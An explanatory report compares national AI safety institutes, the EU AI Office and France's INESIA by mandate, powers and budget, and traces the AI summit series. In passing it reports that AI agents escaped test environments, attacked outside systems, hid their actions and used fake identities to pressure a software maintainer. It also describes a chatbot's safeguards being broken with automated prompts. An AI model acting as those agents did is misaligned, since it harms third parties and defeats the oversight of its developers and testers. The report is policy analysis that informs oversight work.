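# Why national AI safety institutes have different mandates, and how governments' views on existential risk shape AI summits

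## What national AI safety institutes and the AI summits are

An AI safety institute is a public body with technical staff that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence for a government. The United Kingdom launched the first one on 2 November 2023, the closing day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own the same month, and about ten other governments have followed, most recently Germany in June 2026. Most of the institutes only do research and testing, but the European Union's equivalent also enforces a law. The institutes have no common list of risks that they all study. The summit has become a series, with a new host each time.

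### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023), prepared for the Bletchley summit, gave the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. Those models no longer qualify because newer ones are more capable. A more recent example is Claude Mythos, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world.

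An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes two at the UK institute. In one, staff had models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The models could finish it much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours. The other tested a chatbot's safeguards. When the chatbot refused to give instructions for making anthrax, staff used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. Such tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have failed to draw the ability out. The UK institute has never offered to certify a model as safe.

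Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not be permanent. For example, if someone used an AI system to help engineer a virus that killed millions of people, the survivors could still rebuild. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for the British parliament, gives the example of artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans, which might not share human values and might be impossible to control. Experts disagree about whether such a system is possible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes another permanent outcome, in which people survive but AI marginalises them for good.

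Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, but definitions differ on how severe the problem must be. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, uses a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

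Two incidents from the summer of 2026 count as loss of control under the low bar but not under the high one. According to Rough, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision) broke out of their test environment during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, reached the internet, attacked the systems of the machine-learning company Hugging Face, and tried to hide what they had done. In July, agents under evaluation at the UK institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that one of them tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. Neither incident meets the high bar, since nothing suggests that regaining control was very costly, let alone impossible. A minister can therefore worry about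 loss of control, and fund research on it, without holding any view about human extinction.

People can also lose control without any AI system evading them, if they hand important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or because they have come to trust the results. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report called this passive loss of control.

### Why governments wanted experts of their own

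In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He later told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even them. The British government had almost no one who could check what they told it. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of the government's new AI taskforce that June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Hogarth gave those figures in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), where he also complained that without such expertise in government, AI companies would go on "marking their own homework".

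The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them. There was no common standard of quality, and governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. Testing whether a model would help somebody build a weapon may also require very sensitive knowledge about such weapons, and the paper concluded that only governments could run evaluations on matters of national security.

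Timing was another reason to create the institutes. In technology policy, the Collingridge dilemma is that a government can steer a new technology most easily before anyone knows its effects, but by the time the effects are clear, the technology has spread too far to change easily. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* presented the new British, American and Singaporean bodies as an attempt to escape this dilemma by gathering information early. The Center, an American non-profit, was hardly neutral because it was a partner of the British taskforce, but the reasoning holds for any technology that develops faster than legislation.

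A government could do all of this without believing that AI might end humanity, since one that feared only cyberattacks would have needed the same staff. But the British government raised the larger fear from the start. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it promised work on risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, which it described as the most unlikely but extreme risk.

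### From a British taskforce to a dozen institutes

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. The government gave the taskforce an initial £100 million and modelled it on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023, 11 weeks after Ian Hogarth began leading it. By then it had recruited researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, and the leading companies had promised them deep access to their models.

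Sunak announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become a permanent institute, which launched at Bletchley a week later. The institute's job was narrower than that of the taskforce, which had also worked on finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British AI capabilities. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that this work stayed in the department, and only the safety research and evaluations moved to the institute. The UK thus separated AI testing from AI promotion at the outset. The institute had over 30 technical researchers by spring 2024 and now has about 100 employees. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

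The American institute dates from the same month as the British one and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, with its AI Office, came next in early 2024. South Korea announced its plan for an institute at the Seoul summit that May, and Canada announced its own the same year. France instead began with two existing research institutions. In May 2024 the metrology laboratory LNE and the computer science institute Inria announced a joint programme for evaluating general-purpose models. The government later created INESIA, a national institute that coordinates public bodies like these.

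The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) calls the UK institute the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. That is doubtful for the United States, because the British and American governments announced their institutes in the same month. There is better evidence that Australia followed the British model, since the UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, met government leaders there in 2025, a year before the country opened its own centre. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a think tank brief, finds that only the British, American and Japanese institutes closely resembled one another. All three were technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. IAPS treats the bodies in the EU, Canada, France and Singapore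 as comparable but distinct.

This is also why published counts vary. Wählisch lists Kenya and South Korea among the places that have set up institutes but leaves out China, while The New York Times names China but not the other two.

 

Germany is the latest country to set up an AI safety institute. In November 2023 its government said only that it was "interestedly taking notice" of the British institute, but on 8 June 2026 its National Security Council decided to create a German one. The idea drew wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the German financial system. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a modest start as a virtual institution that draws on existing capacity at the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network regulator. Unlike the British institute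 of 2023, it is to assess the opportunities of advanced models as well as their risks.

### The summits

Each summit in the series has had its own host and title. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Switzerland offered to host the next one, in Geneva in 2027, and its president named the United Arab Emirates as the host for 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates for Geneva.

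| Date | Place | Host | Official name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea | AI Seoul Summit |
| February 2025 | Paris | France | AI Action Summit |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | India | India AI Impact Summit |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit 2027 |
| 2028 (planned) | Not yet announced | United Arab Emirates | Not yet announced |

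### The International Network

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. The network's founding document, the Seoul Statement, discusses advancing the science of AI safety and making the institutes' work compatible. It suggests that members might coordinate research or develop evaluations together, but as CSIS pointed out, it sets no specific goals and no mechanism for reaching them.

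The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Having an institute is separate from belonging to the Network. France, Kenya and Australia joined before they had a body called an AI safety institute, while India and China are still outside. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement and seemed likely to join until September 2024, when the US government announced that the last place would go to Kenya. Germany's joint statements with Britain and France indicate that its new institute will join.

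In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its work is technical. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Network's first guidance document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full capabilities. Governments can agree on these methods while wanting different things from AI. The US centre's parent agency, NIST (2026), said the centre would use the Network's discussions to advocate for American interests.

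### Two questions

The institutes' mandates differ, even though the institutes arose from much the same shortage of expertise and can agree on how to run a test. The argument over the German institute illustrates the choices involved. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, wants it to concentrate on threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment and healthcare too, as Wählisch reports. Since this disagreement is within one country, a national attitude to AI cannot be the whole explanation for a mandate.

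The other question is whether a host government's view of existential risk shapes its summit. Only the first summit, hosted by Britain, had "safety" in its title, but that alone does not show that later hosts took existential risk less seriously. A host may choose subjects to promote its companies or satisfy its guests, whatever it believes about extinction. Answering the question therefore requires working out each host's view from what it says, funds and legislates, and then comparing that view with its summit agenda.

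## What a mandate contains: tasks, powers and place in government

The dispute over Germany's institute concerns one part of its mandate, the range of risks it covers. A mandate also includes a body's tasks (testing, research, standards, coordination), its legal powers, the ministry it belongs to, and its resources (money, staff and computing power). Two bodies can match on one part and differ on the rest.

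The UK's AI Security Institute belongs to the science ministry, and the US centre belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Neither can force a company to hand over a model or delay a release, but they study different risks. The UK institute lists research on cyberattacks, companies' safeguards, whether AI systems behave as intended, whether they could copy themselves or evade control, and how they might sway people's views. The US centre has a narrower list. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its official page under the name it adopted in autumn 2026, the centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also has tasks with no British counterpart, such as assessing rival countries' AI systems and guarding American technology against foreign regulation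 that it considers unnecessary. Its budget is roughly an eighth of the UK institute's.

### The first-wave study

In their IAPS brief, Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". They compared the three using public documents, such as strategy papers and the institutes' websites, available in August and September 2024. They found that all three had technical staff, a safety mandate and no regulatory power, and that evaluations were their core activity. The institutes' other work grew out of testing. Research improved the tests, standards needed tests to measure against, and shared tests gave governments something concrete to cooperate on. Araujo, Fort and Guest considered the lack of regulatory power a strength because it spared the institutes bureaucracy and political fights.

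Some of this similarity comes from the method, because the three institutes were grouped for being alike, and four other bodies that were different or too new to judge were set aside. Public documents are also a better guide to what the institutes plan than to what they have done. In 2024 only the UK institute had published substantial evaluations, and Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. Yet *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a survey from the same period by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives research and development as the Japanese institute's main role.

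Critics had already found several faults with this kind of institute. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that companies can game tests of AI models, that the tests cover bias poorly, and that testing a model in isolation shows little about its effects where people use it. American interest groups complained that a focus on safety would hold back innovation while the United States was competing with China. Others worried about duplication, since organisations such as ISO already write international standards and each new institute running the same general tests adds less than the one before. Araujo, Fort and Guest replied that duplicate institutions can be an extra line of defence, and that specialists might speed up the slow work of standards bodies.

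The complaint about institutes' closeness to industry is harder to answer. An institute cannot test an unreleased model unless the company provides it, so it has a reason not to upset the company. The recommendations were transparency and leaving regulation to other agencies.

Transparency has since declined in the United States. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. In June, a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) addressed reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. By November it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute still publishes results about named products. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier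 OpenAI models had.

The American mandate has also moved towards what the critics of 2024 wanted. Slides by NIST (2026) from March list the spread of AI through the US economy first among the centre's focus areas, and the adoption of American AI abroad second. Neither the British nor the American body has gained any power to regulate, but the phrase "clear mandate" for safety now fits the British one much better. The 2024 brief predicted a second wave of institutes that would promote innovation alongside safety. It suggested that France might start this wave and that the model could appeal to developing countries in particular. The American institute, which belongs to the first wave, has since moved in the same direction.

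### Seven bodies compared

Budgets are hard to compare because sources disagree, even about one country. The UK institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. ABC News reports that the US centre has $10 million a year, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the figure at $11.0 million, and the think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million. Even the highest US figure is less than a fifth of the British one. The Trump administration has asked Congress to raise the amount to $28.0 million for fiscal year 2027. Jay Obernolte, a congressman who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

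Singapore made its Digital Trust Centre its safety institute. The centre had received a S$50 million set-up grant in 2022, before that role existed. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute. Neither IAPS nor the Centre for Future Generations could establish what Japan spends on its institute. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute. India announced a "hub and spoke" design in January 2025, in which a government hub distributes projects among universities and research centres.

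| Country | Tasks | Can it compel companies? | Range of risks | Parent ministry or agency | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Testing before and after release, research, grants | No | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse; loss of control; influence on people; resilience of society | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £66m a year; over 100 technical staff |
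| United States | Testing, voluntary standards, assessment of foreign models | No | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; backdoors in foreign models | Department of Commerce, through NIST | $10m to $15m a year, depending on the source |
| Japan | Surveys, study of evaluation methods, standards | No | AI safety in general, including business use | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, through its IT promotion agency | Unclear in 2024 |
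| Singapore | Testing, research on safe design, tracing of AI-generated content | No | Safety of models; trust in online content | Infocomm Media Development Authority | S$50m set-up grant in 2022 |
| Canada | Research and testing | No | Advanced AI in general | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50m over five years from 2024 |
| South Korea | Testing and research | No | Technical failure, misuse, loss of control | Ministry of Science and ICT, through ETRI | Draws on its host institute |
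| India | Research through partner institutions | No | Bias, deepfakes, risks particular to Indian society | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Draws on its partners |

None of the seven can compel a company to do anything. The EU AI Office is the only comparable body that can, because it enforces a law. The rest can test an unreleased frontier model only if its developer consents.

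### How voluntary access works

In the United States, the company and the centre first sign an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the company then provides a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Experts from other agencies may join the testing, some of it in classified settings, and they give feedback through a taskforce that the centre convenes. The company decides what to do with the results, since the agreements provide only for "voluntary product improvements".

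An executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a separate procedure for models with advanced cyber abilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. NIST has only a consulting role. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. The White House finalised the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline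 to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

The UK institute relies on consent too. It says its work with companies gives it privileged access to their development approaches, but The New York Times reported that it receives no information on how they train their models. Outsiders have trouble finding out which companies cooperate. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. In a written answer, the minister declined to give "a running commentary" on which models the institute was testing (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

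Companies have reasons to cooperate even with an institute that has no legal powers. IAPS suggests that they fear stricter rules if they refuse. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the UK institute because it did the best work. A company may also learn about weapons risks that its own staff lack the clearance to know about. These reasons can weaken, and the institute then has few other ways to secure cooperation.

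### What a body can do when a company refuses

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the UK institute early access, although it had given access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times, describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute can test most products after release without the developer's permission. But Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, so the institute would have needed its permission for later testing too.

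The institute could press its case with Anthropic, ask ministers to intervene, or announce that it had not tested the model, but it could not fine the company or delay the launch. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had defended the voluntary system a month earlier without ruling out a legal duty, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal to go further and create a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for public release.

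The US centre has no more power than the UK institute, but its parent, the Commerce Department, has more. On 12 June 2026 the department used export control law to order Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts unclear. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off all its customers. Two weeks later the department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

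An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. The lockdown was not a punishment for refusing a test, but an American company considering refusing the centre must now take into account what the department above the centre might do. The UK institute has no such backing when dealing with a company based in San Francisco.

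### Possible causes of the differences

Existing agencies are one likely reason that institutes' mandates differ. The United States put its institute in NIST, which had already published a widely used framework for managing AI risks, and the new institute naturally took on standards work. Britain built a new organisation and left standard-setting to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. These two cases fit the explanation well, at least for differences in tasks.

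An institute's powers seem to depend much more on whether there is a specific law to enforce than on the country's legal tradition. The EU had been drafting its AI Act since 2021, and it gave its AI Office the job of enforcing the Act. Japan has a civil law system and Britain a common law one, yet neither country's institute can compel a company to do anything.

The presence of frontier companies only partly explains how the institutes differ. The United States has most of the leading developers, and its centre tests unreleased models, whereas Japan's institute planned to rely on evaluations done elsewhere. But the US centre has a fraction of the British institute's budget. Having the companies at home seems to give a government leverage, though it does not necessarily lead the government to spend more on testing.

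The last possible explanation is the parent ministry, but the change of president better explains why the American institute's mandate changed. Japan and the United States both put their institutes under ministries that promote business, and both institutes have commercial aims. The Japanese institute, for example, hopes its work on standards will strengthen the local business environment. But the American institute was already in the Commerce Department in 2024, when its three official goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread safety practices and support coordination on safety. It was still there in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into what the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called a "pro-innovation" centre.

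The body that an institute officially belongs to may not be the one in charge of it, either. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan for three senior officials of the centre to report to two White House officials. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited those two to help manage the centre. Some critics told ABC News that the arrangement could politicise the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money.

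These comparisons cover too few countries to prove much, but they suggest that different parts of a mandate have different causes. An institute's tasks depend a good deal on which agencies already exist, and its powers depend on whether there is a law to enforce. The range of risks in the American institute's mandate changed when the government changed.

### China as a hard case

Whether China has an AI safety institute depends on how strictly one requires such an institute to be a public body. The obvious candidate in 2024 was the Chinese AI Safety Network, a group of Chinese organisations that work on AI safety. IAPS found little sign of government involvement. The network had a website in English but none in Chinese, and the projects listed there may have been work its members would have done anyway. Another candidate, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February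 2025 and is also a coalition of existing institutions. France's INESIA coordinates existing institutions too, but it meets the requirement more clearly because the French government created it and its members are public bodies.

China nevertheless does some of the work that other countries give to an institute. A national standards committee, TC260, has published guidance on testing the output of generative AI systems. It covers risks that would be familiar anywhere, such as ethnic discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets, as well as risks particular to China, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The guidance also tells companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, such as AI that deceives humans, copies itself or helps to produce biological weapons, but it requires no specific measures against them.

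Neither coalition meets the strict definition, but that does not mean the Chinese government ignores the risks that institutes elsewhere study. A count of institutes shows which governments have chosen this type of organisation, and a government can give the same tasks to a standards committee.

### The same fifty testers in three places

Suppose a government's fifty testers find that an unreleased model can break into a power grid's control systems with almost no human help. The company plans to release it in two weeks. What the testers can do about the result depends on where they work, even if their skills, budget and evidence are the same.

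In a standards agency, they would report the problem to the company and ask it to strengthen the safeguards. They could then write guidelines for other developers to test for the same ability, and publish their findings if their superiors allowed it. None of this would be binding, and good guidelines take far longer than two weeks to write. If the company released the model on schedule, the agency would have to rely on a more powerful part of the government to step in, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

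In a security secretariat, the testers could have the head of government briefed the same day. Their colleagues could warn the grid operators, start fixing the weaknesses, and find out whether hostile states had a similar model. But the result would probably be secret, so other developers and foreign institutes might never learn of it, and nobody outside could check it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the new American procedure, in which the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. A security agency might also want to use the model's abilities itself. The Congressional Research Service notes that the American review period gives agencies time to examine models for offensive as well as defensive uses.

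A regulator with the right powers could order the company to delay the release or fix the model first, and fine it if it refused. The company could challenge the order in court, so the regulator would need stronger evidence than the other two, and a single alarming test run might not be enough. Companies might also become less open with testers whose findings could lead to a penalty. But the company could not simply turn the testers away, and IAPS concedes that rules may be technically sounder when the people who write them also understand the tests.

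## The EU AI Office and France's INESIA: a regulator and a coordinating body

The EU AI Office can demand access to a model over its developer's objections, keep the model off the European market and fine the developer. France's INESIA has no power over developers and is not a separate legal entity.

The AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission, and it tests models mainly to check whether companies are obeying the law. In June 2026 it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* takes these figures from a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy. The Next Web, a technology news site, put the unit at 36 people a few weeks later. On its own, the unit would resemble an AI safety institute, since its technical staff study advanced models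 for a public authority.

### Which models the law covers

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in this group if it has "high impact capabilities". The Commission presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition). A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations per second would need almost four months to reach that number. The developer can contest the presumption.

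Counting operations is convenient because a developer can do it before anyone has tested the model. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computation. The Commission can therefore add a model below the threshold to the group, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of outside experts. It can also change the threshold. The rules apply to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

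### What developers must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

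The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote and the Commission endorsed in 2025, is meant to provide that detail. Most leading Western developers have signed it, but Meta has not (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

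The Code names four risks that developers of these models must always assess, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. For each risk, the developer estimates how likely and how severe it is, then decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The developer writes the framework for these decisions, so it makes the first judgement of what counts as acceptable.

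Signatories of the Code have also promised to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). This commits them to considering loss of control well before release. An EU official who doubts that AI could ever escape human control still has to check that developers have assessed the possibility.

### What the Office can demand and impose

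The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A recent amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed other obligations but did not change this date, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Commission formally holds the enforcement powers, and the AI Office carries out the enforcement.

The mildest step the Commission can take is to request information. Under Article 91, it can ask developers for the documentation they have to keep and for anything else it needs to judge whether they are complying. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers.

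The Commission can also test the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out what access the Commission can demand, including the source code, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour) and anything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can make the developer turn off its logging, so that the developer cannot see what the testers tried. It can also appoint outside experts to do the testing, after considering any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the past 12 months.

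If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. Under Article 93, it can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are formally requests, a developer that ignores one risks a fine. The developer can instead offer its own commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

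Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Before fining a company, it must send its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply.

That procedure is far too slow to stop a release two weeks away. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and these can include keeping a model off the market. It must find both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and that the developer appears, on first examination (prima facie), to have broken the Act. A company that is about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards has probably also failed in its duty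 to reduce systemic risk, which would be a breach of the Act.

None of this amounts to a licensing system. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced models must be evaluated before they reach the EU market. But the developer does that evaluation and does not have to wait for the Office to approve the result.

The Office also has few testers relative to its powers. It could demand the weights of several models on the same day, but it would struggle to examine them all. Its safety unit has less than half as many people as the UK institute's technical staff. Virkkunen announced a plan to expand the EU's evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity, by 2027. In the meantime, the Commission is seeking help from its Scientific Panel and from specialised AI safety firms, according to Bertuzzi.

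### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed a similar incident in September.

By then the Commission had sent developers its first formal requests for information, covering security, external testing and monitoring after release. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. On 9 October the Commission also convened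 a special meeting of the Scientific Panel about loss-of-control incidents.

As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. It could do so in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Among other things, the Commission wants to know whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations.

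The biggest legal obstacle is Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to them. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a product reaches the market. It is hard to say what such a law requires when a model does damage before then.

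The Commission holds that a developer's duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Bloomberg's sources suggested that it might treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research. There is a good reason to read the Act this way, since developers have to assess a model's risks before they release it, which would make no sense if their duties began only at release. But this argument works best for a model that the company later sells in Europe, because a model that never leaves the laboratory has no release for the assessment to precede.

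Pistillo, who works at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposes instead that the Act covers a model once the company puts it to use internally, for example to write code or help train its successor. The Act would not cover testing before internal use, or models developed and used only for scientific research. This reading would bring many unreleased models under the law, but perhaps not an agent that escapes during an evaluation.

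Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is operating in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial, and neither company planned for its agents to get out. The Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets the rules for general-purpose models, but its *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. If a company challenges a fine, the answer will probably take years.

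The Commission has already taken the broad view in one case. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit the report that the Act required on this incident.

### INESIA

The French government launched INESIA on 31 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The institute has no legal personality, so it cannot employ anyone, sign an agreement with a developer or go to court in its own name. Two government bodies direct it. The SGDSN is the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, and the DGE is the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, whose main job is to support French business.

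Four members do the technical work. ANSSI is the national cybersecurity agency, and the French news site ActuIA describes its part in INESIA as one of several recent efforts against growing cyber threats. Inria and LNE are the two research institutions that France began with in 2024. PEReN is a team of data scientists that helps French regulators examine digital services.

At the launch, the government asked INESIA to analyse systemic risks to national security, support the implementation of AI regulation, and evaluate the performance and reliability of models. These evaluations are useful to companies that want to buy or sell AI, which helps to explain why a business directorate shares control of INESIA with a defence secretariat. France also took part in the International Network's joint tests in 2025, including one of AI agents working in different languages. Such tests improve testing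 methods, but ministers cannot use them to judge whether a particular new model is dangerous.

It seems fairest to call INESIA a coordinating body that does some of an AI safety institute's work through its members. Whether it is an institute itself depends on whether an institute needs its own staff. INESIA's members have the right expertise, but their staff have other work. If ANSSI's specialists had to respond to a cyberattack on French hospitals, INESIA would have no staff of its own to take over their tests.

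### Why an EU country needs a different kind of institute

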